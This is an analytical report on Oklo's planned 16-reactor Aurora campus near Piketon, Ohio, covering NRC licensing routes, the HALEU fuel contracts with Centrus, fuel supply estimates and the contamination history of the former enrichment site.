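Oklo calls this flow of air the reactor vessel auxiliary cooling system. It runs continuously by natural circulation, so nobody has to start it. Oklo relies on it alone to remove decay heat, both after a normal shutdown and in an emergency. NRC staff told Oklo to address in a future filing whether a single system provides enough diversity and defense in depth, meaning independent layers of protection in case one fails. Cooling through the vessel wall is harder for a larger core, so this could be one of the more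 difficult parts of the Ohio application.

The staff also left open how many people would run the plant. Oklo wants to call the control room an "onsite monitoring room" because automatic controls would keep the reactor stable. The staff accepted the name, since operators could still shut down the reactor from there, but did not decide on staffing. They were reviewing two other Oklo reports on licensing operators and testing staffing plans. The outcome will affect costs in Ohio, where Oklo might want one team to watch several reactors.

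As in 2020, Oklo is trying to persuade the NRC that much of its plant is unimportant to safety. Its approach is better this time because it began with the agency's guidance, has identified some safety-related equipment, and has a written list of what it needs to prove.

### Why approval in Idaho does not cover Ohio

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Ohio reactors need NRC licenses of their own, even if Aurora-INL passes all five DOE steps.

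The NRC can use DOE's work as evidence, though. It already required applicants with a new kind of reactor to prove that the safety features work, either through a combination of analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. In its final rule of October 2026, it added the option of citing a DOE or military authorization of the same design. The rule was due to take effect on November 25, according to *The NRC Will Stop Re-Testing Reactors the Government Already Ran* (Gayed, 2026).

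Two days before that date, the NRC issued guidance that aligns some of its requirements with DOE's, so companies can prepare paperwork that serves both agencies. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas of reactor safety.

How far the NRC will defer to DOE is less clear. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump said that NRC reviews of these designs should focus solely on new risks, not risks DOE had already addressed. The NRC's rule is more cautious: applicants must identify how the DOE authorization satisfies NRC regulations and account for any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. After receiving 136 comments, the agency also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according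 to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026).

For Ohio, those changes will include the source of the fuel, the site and the removal of Aurora-INL's extra test equipment.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. The NRC wrote the new option for designs that have been tested as well as authorized, and Aurora-INL has not run. On the November call, Oklo discussed a start in 2028 or 2029 and did not expect to move its final DOE safety analysis forward until 2028, according to AlphaSense. If Oklo applies for Ohio in 2027, it can offer the NRC the preliminary analysis that DOE approved, the EBR-II record and component tests, but no results from a working Aurora. If it waits for those results, the application will be much stronger, but Phase 1 could not open in 2030.

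### From the first meeting to the first fuel

Oklo has been preparing for a combined license. The process starts with voluntary pre-application work, in which a company meets NRC staff and sends them short papers on its plans. The staff reply with comments that don't bind either side. An Oklo spokesperson said the company had booked hundreds of hours of these conversations, according to NucNet's *Aurora-INL advanced nuclear plant now expected to begin operations in 2028*. Oklo also held many meetings before 2020, but the NRC complained that the company then changed the design and left the staff's feedback out of its application.

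A topical report, like the one on design criteria, goes further because the NRC reviews one subject and issues a formal evaluation that the company can cite in each later application. This completes some of the review early, but an approved report can still leave difficult questions for the application.

The application has to contain the complete design, a safety analysis, site data, an environmental report, and security and emergency plans. A company that is not a regulated utility also has to show that it has the money to build the plant or can reasonably expect to get it. Oklo could probably show this for a two-unit Phase 1 at the illustrative cost of $1.5 billion. A single application for all 16 units would need a much better explanation of where the money would come from.

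NRC staff then spend a month or two on the acceptance check, in which they decide whether the application is complete enough to review on a predictable schedule. If it is, they docket it.

During the safety review, staff audit the company's calculations and send written questions, usually with 30 days to answer. The NRC can deny an application if the company doesn't answer, and it denied Oklo's application under this rule. If the review goes well, the staff publish a safety evaluation. An outside panel of engineers and scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examines new designs.

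The environmental review runs at the same time and covers how building and operating the plant would affect water, wildlife, historic sites and people nearby. In Pike County, the reviewers would also have to consider pollution left by decades of uranium enrichment. If Oklo plans 16 reactors, the NRC may want to examine their combined effect even if the first application covers only two.

The next step is a hearing, which federal law has long required for a new power reactor even if nobody objects. Local residents and other groups can ask to take part, but they must show that the plant could affect them and raise a specific objection. A contested hearing can add months, though most of the work can happen while the staff finish their reviews.

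If the NRC issues the license, Oklo can start building the safety-related parts. It will have to build the plant it described or ask the NRC for changes. Vogtle's builders needed well over a hundred license amendments, partly because they started with drawings that were not detailed enough. Building Aurora-INL in Idaho first should help Oklo avoid some of these amendments, provided it waits to finalize the Ohio design until it has learned from that project.

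The license would also list the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. NRC inspectors visit the site and the factories, and the agency must confirm that every item is complete before Oklo can load fuel. Residents can again request a hearing at this stage, but only about whether the plant meets the listed criteria. The NRC also has to license the operators. After loading fuel, Oklo would bring the reactor to criticality and raise its power in steps.

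### The four sets of rules

Federal regulations now offer several routes to a power reactor license, each known by its part number in the NRC's rulebook.

| | How it works | Status | Use for Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | A construction permit, then a separate operating license | In force | Oklo could start building with a preliminary design, but would face a second full review later |
| Part 52 | One combined license to build and operate | In force | The route Oklo has prepared for, but the design has to be complete when it applies |
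| Part 53 | Permits or combined licenses for any reactor type, with more freedom in how to prove safety | In force since April 29, 2026; optional | Written with reactors like the Aurora in mind, but new to everyone |
| Part 57 | One joint application for many reactors of essentially the same design | Proposed on May 1, 2026; still a proposal on October 22 | Well suited to 16 copies, if a 75 MWe Aurora qualifies |

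Part 53 does not replace the older rules, Parts 50 and 52. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026) gives its start date as April 29. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older rules. The NRC wrote many of the older requirements for water-cooled reactors, so the developer of a sodium-cooled plant has to request exemptions or explain why a rule doesn't apply. Oklo wrote its design criteria to meet a Part 52 requirement, so switching to Part 53 would require some rework.

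Oklo has shown more interest in Part 57. In May 2026 it told investors that it expected to be able to use the new rules by the end of the year and that they would suit its plan to build a fleet, according to StatementDog's *Oklo Inc. (OKLO) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the call. AllMind's *OKLO Q1 2026 Earnings Call* reports that Oklo also cited review targets of 6 to 12 months. The proposal would let a company submit one application for a construction permit and any number of operating licenses, at one site or several, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

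Oklo may not be able to use Part 57. The NRC drafted it for microreactors, which usually produce no more than a few tens of megawatts, and for "other reactors with comparable risk profiles." The 2020 Aurora would have fitted easily, but the current design is much larger and contains far more radioactive material. To qualify, Oklo would probably have to show that even a severe accident would do little harm outside the site. That would again raise the question of the worst accident the NRC should assume, which Oklo failed to answer in 2020.

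The older rules may also change. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. Oklo therefore has some reason to wait and see which rules the NRC keeps, but each month it waits leaves less time in the Ohio schedule.

Part 50 deserves more attention than it gets if Oklo wants to start building soon. A Part 52 application needs complete design information, and Oklo is still working toward a final safety analysis of its Aurora design in Idaho. TerraPower, whose Wyoming plant is also a sodium-cooled fast reactor, applied for a construction permit under Part 50 with a preliminary design. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application. But TerraPower is spending heavily on a plant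 that it does not yet have a license to operate.

### The ADVANCE Act and the 18-month limit

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with bipartisan support. The act cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and required the agency to add efficiency to its mission statement alongside safety. It also created a faster process for some combined licenses, in which the staff finish their technical work within 18 months and the agency decides within 25.

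Phase 1 would not qualify for that track. The reactor has to match a design that the NRC has already certified or licensed, and the site has to be at or right beside one where a licensed commercial reactor operates or has operated. No Aurora has an NRC license, and Pike County has had enrichment plants but no power reactor. Once Phase 1 was running, the later units in Ohio could meet both conditions.

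Trump's executive order is simpler and broader. It told the NRC to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on building and operating a new reactor of any type, half the standard schedule that applied to Oklo in 2020. It also called for caps on the agency's fees, which gives the NRC a financial reason to finish on time. The order gives a company no right to sue if the agency takes longer, and the NRC can pause the deadline when the applicant is at fault.

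That last exception would have covered Oklo's 2020 application, and a deadline for the agency would not have produced the analysis the application lacked. The NRC says its staff spent most of the review waiting for information or reading material that was too general to use, and that the technical review was on hold at Oklo's request for about half the time.

Eighteen months looks achievable for a well-prepared application. TerraPower's review is good evidence of this, although it covered a preliminary design. The NRC's review of Oklo's design criteria is less encouraging, because it took eight and a half months to approve a list of requirements, and a full application contains much more. Oklo called that pace fast, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Oklo Inc Earnings Call & Business Update*, and it was fast by past standards.

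If Oklo applied at the start of 2027 and the NRC took all 18 months, the license would arrive in mid-2028. Aurora-INL would start up around then at the earliest.

### Licensing sixteen copies

Oklo's plan depends on the second license being much easier than the first. Under Part 52, one company usually files a reference application that settles the design questions, and later applicants copy those sections word for word. NRC staff then confirm that the design is the same and concentrate on what has changed. According to Scott, Oklo said the groundwork for one Aurora can serve later projects.

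Aurora-INL would have been the natural reference plant. Moving it to DOE authorization saved Oklo time in Idaho, but the company gave up, for now, an NRC license that the Ohio project could have copied. Oklo still hopes to get one for Aurora-INL later, and AlphaSense reported that the timing would depend on operating milestones and other factors. Unless that license comes first, or another Aurora overtakes Ohio, Phase 1 will be the first of the current Auroras to go through a full NRC review. Its review would then be the slow one, and the 14 units after it would benefit from it.

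For those 14, the NRC would not need to repeat its review of the core, the fuel or the air cooling system unless Oklo changed them, and then it would review only the affected parts. Oklo has mentioned Auroras of 100 MWe and above, and it expects to cut costs after the first few plants, presumably by changing the design. Such changes would slow the reviews, so Oklo will probably accept some delay and forgo some improvements.

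The NRC would also need to resolve most site questions only once, since all 16 reactors would stand on the same 206 acres. It has to know how strongly the ground could shake, how high floodwater could rise, what storms to expect, how many people live nearby and whether they could leave in an emergency. It would also consider hazards from nearby industry, including the enrichment plant next door. Oklo could settle many of these questions in advance with an early site permit, another option under Part 52, but there is no sign that it has asked for one. Ohio's air and water permits are separate.

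Some safety questions get harder as the number of reactors grows. The NRC would want to know whether a sodium fire in one building could disable the unit beside it, and whether an earthquake could damage several reactors at once and leave too few people to respond. At Fukushima in 2011, trouble at each reactor made the others harder to manage. The safety case for a single Aurora in Idaho does not need to cover these risks.

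### Whether faster reviews are safe

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, thinks the agency can speed up without lowering its standards. In March 2026 he presented Part 53 as a way for new plants to "safely move faster from concept to construction," according to ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Discussing the October rule, he argued that staff can review an application more efficiently when the company shows clearly how DOE's results apply to NRC requirements. This is reasonable because, if DOE has already measured how a reactor responds to a lost pump, the NRC learns little by asking for the same measurement again. Rules designed for water-cooled plants also take up time that reviewers could spend on sodium coolant.

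Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists sees the changes as an attack on the regulator. When Trump signed the order in May 2025, Lyman warned that it would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. Later events have given that warning some support. Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules. The NRC may also rely on evidence from the DOE, which promotes nuclear power. Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary in 2025.

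None of this shows that anyone has approved an unsafe Aurora. The NRC staff's evaluation of the design criteria appears careful and well informed, and they recorded what Oklo had not proved. The risk comes later, when the same staff have a fixed date for a decision and an applicant with a customer waiting. A deadline does little harm to the routine parts of a review but puts the most pressure on new questions, such as whether one passive cooling system is enough for a 200 MW reactor. For Phase 1, the NRC would have to answer those questions without operating data.

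The acceptance check will be an early sign of which of them is right. In 2020 the NRC docketed an incomplete application, then denied it a year and a half later. If Oklo's Ohio application does not address the April 2026 conditions, the agency should send it back, even if that delays the 2030 date.

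## The fuel contract with Centrus

Phase 1 needs fuel as well as a license, and Oklo's November 2026 contracts with Centrus are meant to supply the uranium for that fuel. The contracts replaced a loose understanding with firm orders, which few other parts of the Ohio project have. But Centrus still has to install most of the centrifuges it needs to fill those orders, and Oklo hasn't said where it will turn the uranium into fuel.

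### Why so few companies sell HALEU

A handful of state-owned enterprises in Russia, China and Europe hold nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity, according to a fact sheet from Centrus Energy (2024). This slightly overstates the role of governments, since German utilities own a third of Urenco, the largest European enricher. But there are few suppliers, and almost all of them make only ordinary reactor fuel.

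Until 2022, the only company selling HALEU commercially was Tenex, part of Russia's state nuclear corporation. TerraPower had planned to buy the first core for its Wyoming reactor from Tenex, but gave up that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody else could supply the fuel, so TerraPower delayed the reactor by at least two years.

Congress then passed a law in May 2024 that has banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium, which legally includes HALEU, since August 11 of that year unless DOE grants a waiver, according to a Centrus Energy quarterly report. DOE can grant waivers only through the end of 2027. Centrus has relied on them because it resells Russian uranium to utilities. It announced in *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) that it had secured waivers for its Russian deliveries in 2026 and 2027. These waivers help Centrus sustain its existing business while it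 builds centrifuges, but they will expire before Oklo's first delivery.

HALEU is also scarce because enrichers didn't want to build capacity before reactor companies had placed orders, and reactor companies struggled to raise money without a fuel supply. Prepayments are one way to solve this problem.

### How a centrifuge plant makes it

Uranium arrives at an enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride, or UF6, a compound that turns into a gas when gently heated. All natural fluorine atoms have the same mass, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule with uranium-235 is less than 1 percent lighter than one with uranium-238.

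The difference is so small that operators arrange the centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage passes its slightly enriched gas to the next and sends the depleted gas back to an earlier one. Adding stages raises the enrichment, and adding machines to each stage raises the output.

Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, makes HALEU with 19.75 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.25 percent in the waste. For each kilogram of HALEU, it needs

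(19.75 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 42 kg of natural uranium

When the plant reaches 4.95 percent enrichment, the usual level for ordinary fuel, about 4 kg of those 42 kg remain. About four-fifths of the enrichment work is done by then, because the early stages process much more material. A company that already enriches uranium for ordinary fuel can therefore do most of the work needed to make HALEU. It still needs stronger security, a license for the higher enrichment, and smaller vessels and pipes to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

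The same calculation gives a rough price of $19,000 per kilogram of HALEU. Each kilogram takes about 41 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The estimate assumes $200 per unit and $250 per kilogram of natural uranium as UF6, round numbers close to recent market prices. Centrus will probably charge more, since it has to pay for a new plant. In its 10-K, Oklo described the small US supply as available only "at high prices."

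### What Oklo signed in November

Oklo and Centrus signed a nonbinding letter of intent on fuel in November 2021, when the Aurora was still a microreactor, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo signs on as future customer for Centrus-produced HALEU* (2021). They announced another at the enrichment site on June 18, 2026. *Enriched uranium agreement could fuel job growth in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) noted that they still had no contract.

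The November agreements are binding purchase contracts. Centrus will supply enough HALEU to fuel up to five Auroras for several years, with deliveries from its Pike County plant starting in 2029. Oklo will prepay for some of the fuel, and Centrus will use the money to help build new enrichment capacity.

Oklo listed three uses for the five reactors' worth of HALEU: the first phase of the Ohio campus, future Auroras elsewhere, and later refueling of Aurora-INL. World Nuclear News placed all five reactors at the Ohio campus in its opening paragraph, although it listed the other uses further down. The June letter of intent may explain the confusion. In Centrus Energy's *Oklo, Centrus Sign Letter of Intent to Purchase Nuclear Fuel* (2026), the two companies described the five reactors as part of the 1.2 GW campus. By November, the number of reactors was the same but the fuel could go to more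 places, so Ohio's guaranteed share may have shrunk. Oklo says the contracts cover Phase 1, which needs only two reactors. The other 14 Ohio reactors might get some of the remaining fuel, but they are not guaranteed any.

Neither company has disclosed:

- the quantity of HALEU, or the exact enrichment
- the price, or how it changes with the market
- the size and dates of Oklo's prepayments
- what Centrus owes Oklo if deliveries are late
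- whether Oklo must take the HALEU if its reactors are late

Secrecy is normal in this business. Confidentiality agreements cover many details of Centrus's long-term contracts, according to StatementDog's *Centrus Energy Corp. (LEU) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's August earnings call. But the last two items matter a lot for Ohio because either company could easily miss its dates.

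### From Meta to Oklo to Centrus

The contracts link Meta's data centers to a centrifuge factory in Tennessee:

1. Meta prepays Oklo for electricity.
2. Oklo uses that money to support its prepayments to Centrus.
3. Centrus spends Oklo's money on new centrifuges, along with money from DOE, investors and other customers.
4. From 2029, Centrus delivers HALEU to Oklo.
5. Oklo has the HALEU made into fuel, starts the Ohio reactors, and repays Meta in power.

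The second step weakens the argument that fuel can secure Meta's prepayment. Until 2029, Oklo will have only a claim on Centrus in return for its own prepayments, and no uranium. If Centrus fell behind, Oklo would have neither the cash nor the fuel, and Meta would still be waiting for electricity.

Centrus is a safer company to pay in advance than Oklo. It had $176 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog, and has a large DOE award. By November it had $5.4 billion in contracts and purchase commitments for its new capacity. The bigger danger is probably delay, because the contracts that strengthen Centrus's finances also oblige it to supply many customers.

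### How much fuel the reactors need

Oklo hasn't published the weight of a 75 MWe core. The best clue is DOE's award of five metric tons of HALEU, recovered from EBR-II fuel, for Aurora-INL. The estimates below assume that a reactor's first core uses all five tons. That is plausible, because a reactor producing 200 MW of heat would then generate 40 kilowatts per kilogram of uranium, about the same as a large water-cooled reactor. Five tons could still be too low, because Oklo won access to the fuel when the Aurora was a fiftieth of its present size.

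Centrus has been making HALEU in Pike County since late 2023 with a demonstration cascade of just 16 centrifuges. The cascade produces 900 kg of HALEU a year in the form of UF6, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). Centrus Energy (2023) also gave the rate "as UF6" in a slide presentation, which suggests that the weight includes the fluorine. Fluorine makes up about a third of UF6, so the uranium alone would weigh about 610 kg. At that rate, the cascade would need about eight years to match the five tons awarded to Aurora-INL. If the 900 kg is all uranium, it would need five and a half years.

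Reactors also use up their fuel. At 90 percent of full power, an Aurora would produce 65,700 megawatt-days of heat a year, which means splitting about 69 kg of uranium and plutonium. If Oklo replaced the fuel after 10 percent of its heavy atoms had split, half of what some EBR-II fuel reached, each reactor would need

69 kg ÷ 0.10 = 690 kg of fresh fuel a year

The table applies these estimates to Phase 1, to the five reactors in the contracts, and to the full campus. The last column assumes that Oklo gets the entire output of Centrus's planned 12-ton-a-year plant.

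| Reactors | First cores | Refueling each year | Time to make the first cores at the demonstration rate | Time at 12 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 tons | 1.4 tons | 16 years | 10 months |
| 5 | 25 tons | 3.5 tons | 41 years | 2 years |
| 16 | 80 tons | 11 tons | 131 years | 6 years 8 months |

If the 12 tons also include fluorine, only about eight are uranium, and the times in the last column rise by half.

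Even with these uncertainties, the full campus would use nearly all of the planned plant's output for refueling alone. Urenco cites a DOE projection of about 50 tons of US demand for HALEU by 2035. If that figure is cumulative, the campus's first cores alone would exceed it. If it is annual, Centrus's planned plant would meet about a quarter of it.

Fuel also tightens the project's finances. At $19,000 per kilogram, a first core would cost $95 million and five would cost $475 million, before fabrication. Refueling Phase 1 would cost about $26 million a year, which would use up the roughly $25 million a year that the earlier estimate, with the tax credit, left for all of Phase 1's running costs. Oklo could cut the refueling cost to about $17 million a year by getting more energy from each kilogram, at 15 percent burnup.

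### What Centrus has to build

The HALEU that Centrus has already made won't help Oklo much. Centrus reported making more than 1,900 kg by June 2026, which, counted as UF6, contains about 1.3 tons of uranium, or a quarter of one Aurora core. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) expressed uncertainty about whether Centrus had produced the last 1,000 kg, but Centrus reported that it finished the final 900 kg in mid-June, two weeks early. In any case, DOE owns everything made under the demonstration contract, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fluor to serve as EPC contractor for Centrus’s Piketon plant expansion*.

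DOE gave Centrus a $900 million order in January 2026 to expand the plant, and the two sides finalized the terms that summer. DOE also has an option to buy up to $170 million of HALEU. Centrus plans an initial capacity of 12 tons of HALEU a year, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials noted is double its earlier plan. Centrus expects the first new centrifuges to start in 2029. Until then, it intends to run the 16 existing machines for commercial customers.

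Centrus would have to supply Oklo with HALEU at roughly 16 times the demonstration rate to fuel Phase 1 within about a year of the first deliveries. A plant at its full 12 tons could do this, but one still installing centrifuges probably couldn't. Oklo could halve the amount it needs at first by starting one reactor before the other.

The later phases would need much more fuel. If Oklo built the other 14 reactors between 2030 and 2034, their first cores would take 70 tons, or 17.5 tons a year for four years, plus a growing amount for refueling. Centrus's initial expansion couldn't supply that even if it had no other customers. Nuclear News reported that Centrus could keep expanding if demand justified it, which could prevent a shortage in the 2030s, but neither company has announced the additional orders and construction this would take.

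Oklo also has competition for the first 12 tons. X-energy, which is developing a gas-cooled reactor, agreed in August to buy enrichment services from Centrus for both ordinary fuel and HALEU, according to World Nuclear News' *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement* (2026). In September, the microreactor company Radiant signed a firm multi-year contract (World Nuclear News' *Centrus to supply Radiant with microreactor fuel* (2026)). Nine days later, World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reported a deal with Antares, another reactor developer. Antares will also make prepayments and expects its first HALEU by the end of the decade. Microreactors need little fuel, but X-energy could need a lot. Centrus may also enrich uranium for national defense, and it would be hard to make the government wait behind other customers.

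Centrus appears to be making progress. It builds its centrifuges in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and by November it had finished the first new one and begun shipping. Fluor, a large engineering company, is managing the expansion in Pike County. The centrifuge design has worked in the demonstration cascade for three years, so the main question is how fast Centrus can make and install large numbers of them.

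Oklo could use another supplier, but probably not in time for Phase 1. Urenco expects to deliver HALEU in the early 2030s. It is also expanding its New Mexico plant, which makes ordinary enriched uranium that a HALEU cascade could use as starting material.

### Turning gas into metal fuel

At the June event, Centrus chief executive Amir Vexler praised the efficiency of having fuel manufacturing and power generation on one site, according to Forster. The enrichment plant and the reactors would be next to each other, but Centrus makes uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which an Aurora can't use. Unless someone builds a fuel factory in Pike County, the HALEU will be shipped elsewhere to be made into fuel and then shipped back.

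To make fuel from the UF6, workers react it with hydrogen to remove some of the fluorine, then heat the resulting powder with magnesium, which takes up the rest and leaves uranium metal. They melt the metal with zirconium, cast it into thin rods, seal the rods in steel tubes with a little sodium, and bundle the tubes into assemblies. They have to work in small batches because too much HALEU in one place could start a chain reaction.

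Oklo is equipping a plant at Idaho National Laboratory to fabricate fuel for Aurora-INL. DOE has approved the plant's preliminary safety analysis and selected it for a fuel production pilot program. Manufacturers have begun making the equipment, which Oklo plans to start up in 2027, according to Pulse 2.0's *Oklo*. The plant will give Oklo practice in casting and assembling fuel. Oklo will learn less there about the first steps of fuel production, because the recovered EBR-II uranium is already metal.

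Fuel for the Ohio campus would probably come from a larger commercial plant rather than the pilot-scale one in Idaho. Oklo distinguished the two in its 10-K and said it was doing pre-application work with the NRC for the commercial plant, but it named no site. Oak Ridge is the most likely location, because Oklo wants the fuel center it is planning there to fabricate fuel as well as recycle it.

A fuel fabrication plant would ordinarily need its own NRC license to possess and process enriched uranium, separate from the reactor license. As with reactors, approval under a DOE pilot program wouldn't be enough for routine commercial production. X-energy applied for a license for a HALEU fuel plant in Oak Ridge in April 2022, and the NRC's review took more than three years. The NRC works faster now, and Oklo might persuade the agencies to let it make the first Ohio cores in Idaho, or pay another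 company to make them. But as of early December 2026, Oklo had announced no license application and no contractor for fabrication. This is a larger gap in the Ohio fuel plan than enrichment, for which Oklo has a supplier and a delivery date.

### Surplus weapons material

The government's plutonium stocks are another possible source of fuel for Oklo. The United States has tens of tons of plutonium that it no longer needs for weapons, and DOE had planned to dilute and bury much of it. Oklo wants to mix some with uranium and use the mixture in Auroras until enough HALEU is available.

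Plutonium goes further than uranium-235 in a fast reactor. On its November 2025 call, Oklo equated fuel with about 11 percent plutonium to HALEU at 19 percent. At that ratio, 20 tons of plutonium would make

20 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 180 tons of fuel

or 36 first cores at five tons each, more than twice what the Ohio campus needs. Oklo later gave a range of 160 to 200 tons, according to StatementDog.

In December 2025, Oklo and Los Alamos National Laboratory brought a plutonium-fueled fast system to criticality and measured how it responded to changes in power. The data is useful for designing a future core. But in August 2026, according to a summary of its earnings call, Oklo was still uncertain how much plutonium DOE would allocate and when.

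The main objection is that plutonium can be used in bombs without enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one weapon, so 20 tons would be enough for 2,500. Edwin Lyman and other arms control specialists have long opposed using it in civilian reactors, where more people would handle and transport it. Supporters reply that a reactor destroys some of the plutonium and leaves the rest in highly radioactive spent fuel, which is much harder to steal. That helps once the plutonium has been in a reactor for a while, but fabrication and transport, the most dangerous steps, happen before then.

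Cost is another problem. Plutonium is extremely harmful if inhaled, so workers must handle it in sealed enclosures, under much heavier security than HALEU needs. The government spent billions of dollars on a plant in South Carolina to turn surplus plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors, then canceled it in 2018 as costs soared. Metal fuel for an Aurora might be simpler to make, but Oklo would still need a fabrication plant built for plutonium, and the NRC would have to review a different core. So using plutonium in Phase 1 looks more likely to delay the project than to help it.

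Highly enriched uranium from old weapons would be easier to use. Mixing one ton of uranium enriched to 93 percent uranium-235 with natural uranium makes nearly five tons of HALEU, almost enough for a full core. Oklo mentioned this option in its 10-K but warned that only a few companies have licenses to do the blending, and none do it at commercial scale. The government also needs some of this uranium for naval reactors, and DOE hasn't promised Oklo any for Ohio.

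### Recycled fuel

Oklo's long-term plan is to make fuel from the spent fuel of conventional reactors, which is plentiful. Plutonium makes up about 1 percent of ordinary spent fuel, so a five-ton core with 11 percent plutonium would require about 55 tons of spent fuel. Sixteen cores would require 880 tons, less than half of what US reactors discharge in a year. The true amount would be somewhat higher because plutonium from spent fuel is less potent than weapons plutonium.

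The United States has no commercial plant for recycling used nuclear fuel. Oklo, working with Argonne and Idaho National Laboratory, has completed what it calls the first end-to-end demonstration of the key stages of its recycling process. It has also given the NRC a licensing plan for the Tennessee facility and has discussed taking used fuel from the Tennessee Valley Authority. In August, DeWitte acknowledged that "not every part of this system is commercially operating today."

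Besides the proliferation risk, recycled fuel may cost more than fresh HALEU. Oklo warned investors that its estimates rest on national laboratory studies and that the real costs could be significantly higher. France has recycled spent fuel for decades, using a different method, and has found it more expensive than burying the fuel and buying new uranium. Recycled fuel would compare better if HALEU stayed scarce, because fresh HALEU would then be much more expensive.

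Oklo hopes the Tennessee facility will open by the early 2030s. Even if it does, recycled fuel would come too late for the first cores of Phase 1, though it could help with refueling and with the later Ohio reactors.

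## The Pike County site and its grid connection

Oklo plans to build the campus on 206 acres near Piketon, a village about 65 miles south of Columbus. DOE used to own the land as part of its 3,700-acre reservation around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The plant enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2001, first for weapons and later for commercial reactors. Centrus now runs its centrifuges on the same reservation.

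The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a nonprofit that redevelops the site, helped arrange the sale, which Oklo completed in December 2025. Forster dates the purchase to 2023, probably because Oklo first signed an agreement with SODI that year. The land was cheap. Oklo valued all its land at $5.1 million at the end of 2025, so the site can't have cost much more than $25,000 an acre.

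In 2023, Oklo planned to build two 15 MW Auroras. It later increased the reactor's capacity to 75 MW, bringing the total for the two units to 150 MW, and the plan it announced with Meta added 14 more units. Each of the 16 units would have about 13 acres, including its share of the roads, switchyard and spent fuel storage.

### Contamination and a closed school

The old plant pushed uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. For some years its operators also fed in uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, and this uranium carried traces of neptunium, plutonium and technetium. Workers cleaned equipment with the industrial solvent trichloroethylene, some of which reached the groundwater.

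A multibillion-dollar cleanup began about ten years after enrichment stopped and is still going on, according to Forster. Crews have demolished the first of three process buildings, each covering about 30 acres. DOE is burying much of the debris in a disposal cell on the reservation, so some of the land near Oklo's site will permanently remain a waste site.

Some of the contamination spread beyond the plant. In May 2019 the local school district closed Zahn's Corner Middle School, a few miles away, after Michael Ketterer, a chemist at Northern Arizona University, found enriched uranium in samples from inside the building. A DOE air monitor near the school had also detected traces of neptunium in 2017. DOE replied that the airborne amounts were at least a thousand times below the level that would threaten public health, and that its own early tests at the school had found nothing above natural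 background.

The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Natural uranium always has about the same share of uranium-235, so a higher share means somebody enriched it, and the plant is by far the most likely source. Ketterer's samples are good evidence that material left the site but much weaker evidence that it harmed anyone, which depends on how much people breathed in and for how long. But parents had learned from an outside scientist that there was enriched uranium in a classroom building, and the school stayed closed despite DOE's assurances.

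Oklo still has to ask the same families to trust another nuclear operator, although the company had no part in any of this and the NRC rather than DOE would oversee its Ohio reactors.

### What Oklo has to learn about its land

Oklo has not published soil or groundwater results for the 206 acres. When the federal government gives up land like this, Superfund law generally requires it to promise to clean up any contamination from its own activities that is found later. That limits Oklo's cleanup bill, but finding contamination during excavation could still stop work for months.

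Site characterization should answer this question along with several others that the NRC will ask.

- **Foundations.** Around the old plant, clay and silt lie over a layer of sand and gravel, with shale and sandstone below. Oklo needs boreholes under each planned reactor to learn how deep the rock is and how much the soil would settle.
- **Groundwater.** The sand and gravel carry several of the plant's solvent plumes. If builders pump water out of a deep excavation nearby, they could draw a plume toward it.
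- **Earthquakes and floods.** Southern Ohio has few strong earthquakes, and the reservation stands well above the Scioto River. The NRC reviewed these hazards before it licensed a large centrifuge plant there in 2007, so Oklo has earlier data to work from, but a reactor has to meet stricter requirements.
- **Existing radiation.** Oklo has to measure what is already in the soil, air and water. Otherwise nobody could later tell a leak from an Aurora apart from what the enrichment plant left behind.

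Cooling water could be the hardest item at full size. An Aurora that makes 200 MW of heat and 75 MW of electricity has to get rid of the other 125 MW. If it did so entirely by evaporating water, at about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram, it would use

125 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 52 kg of water per second

or about 1.2 million gallons a day. Phase 1 would need 2.4 million gallons a day and the full campus about 19 million. Air cooling would save most of this water, but the equipment costs more and the plant generates less electricity in hot weather.

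The old plant's history suggests that the valley can supply enough water. At full load the plant drew about 2,000 MW of electricity, nearly all of which became heat that its cooling towers had to remove. Sixteen Auroras would also give off about 2,000 MW of heat. But nobody has needed that much water there since 2001, and Oklo won't be the only company asking for it.

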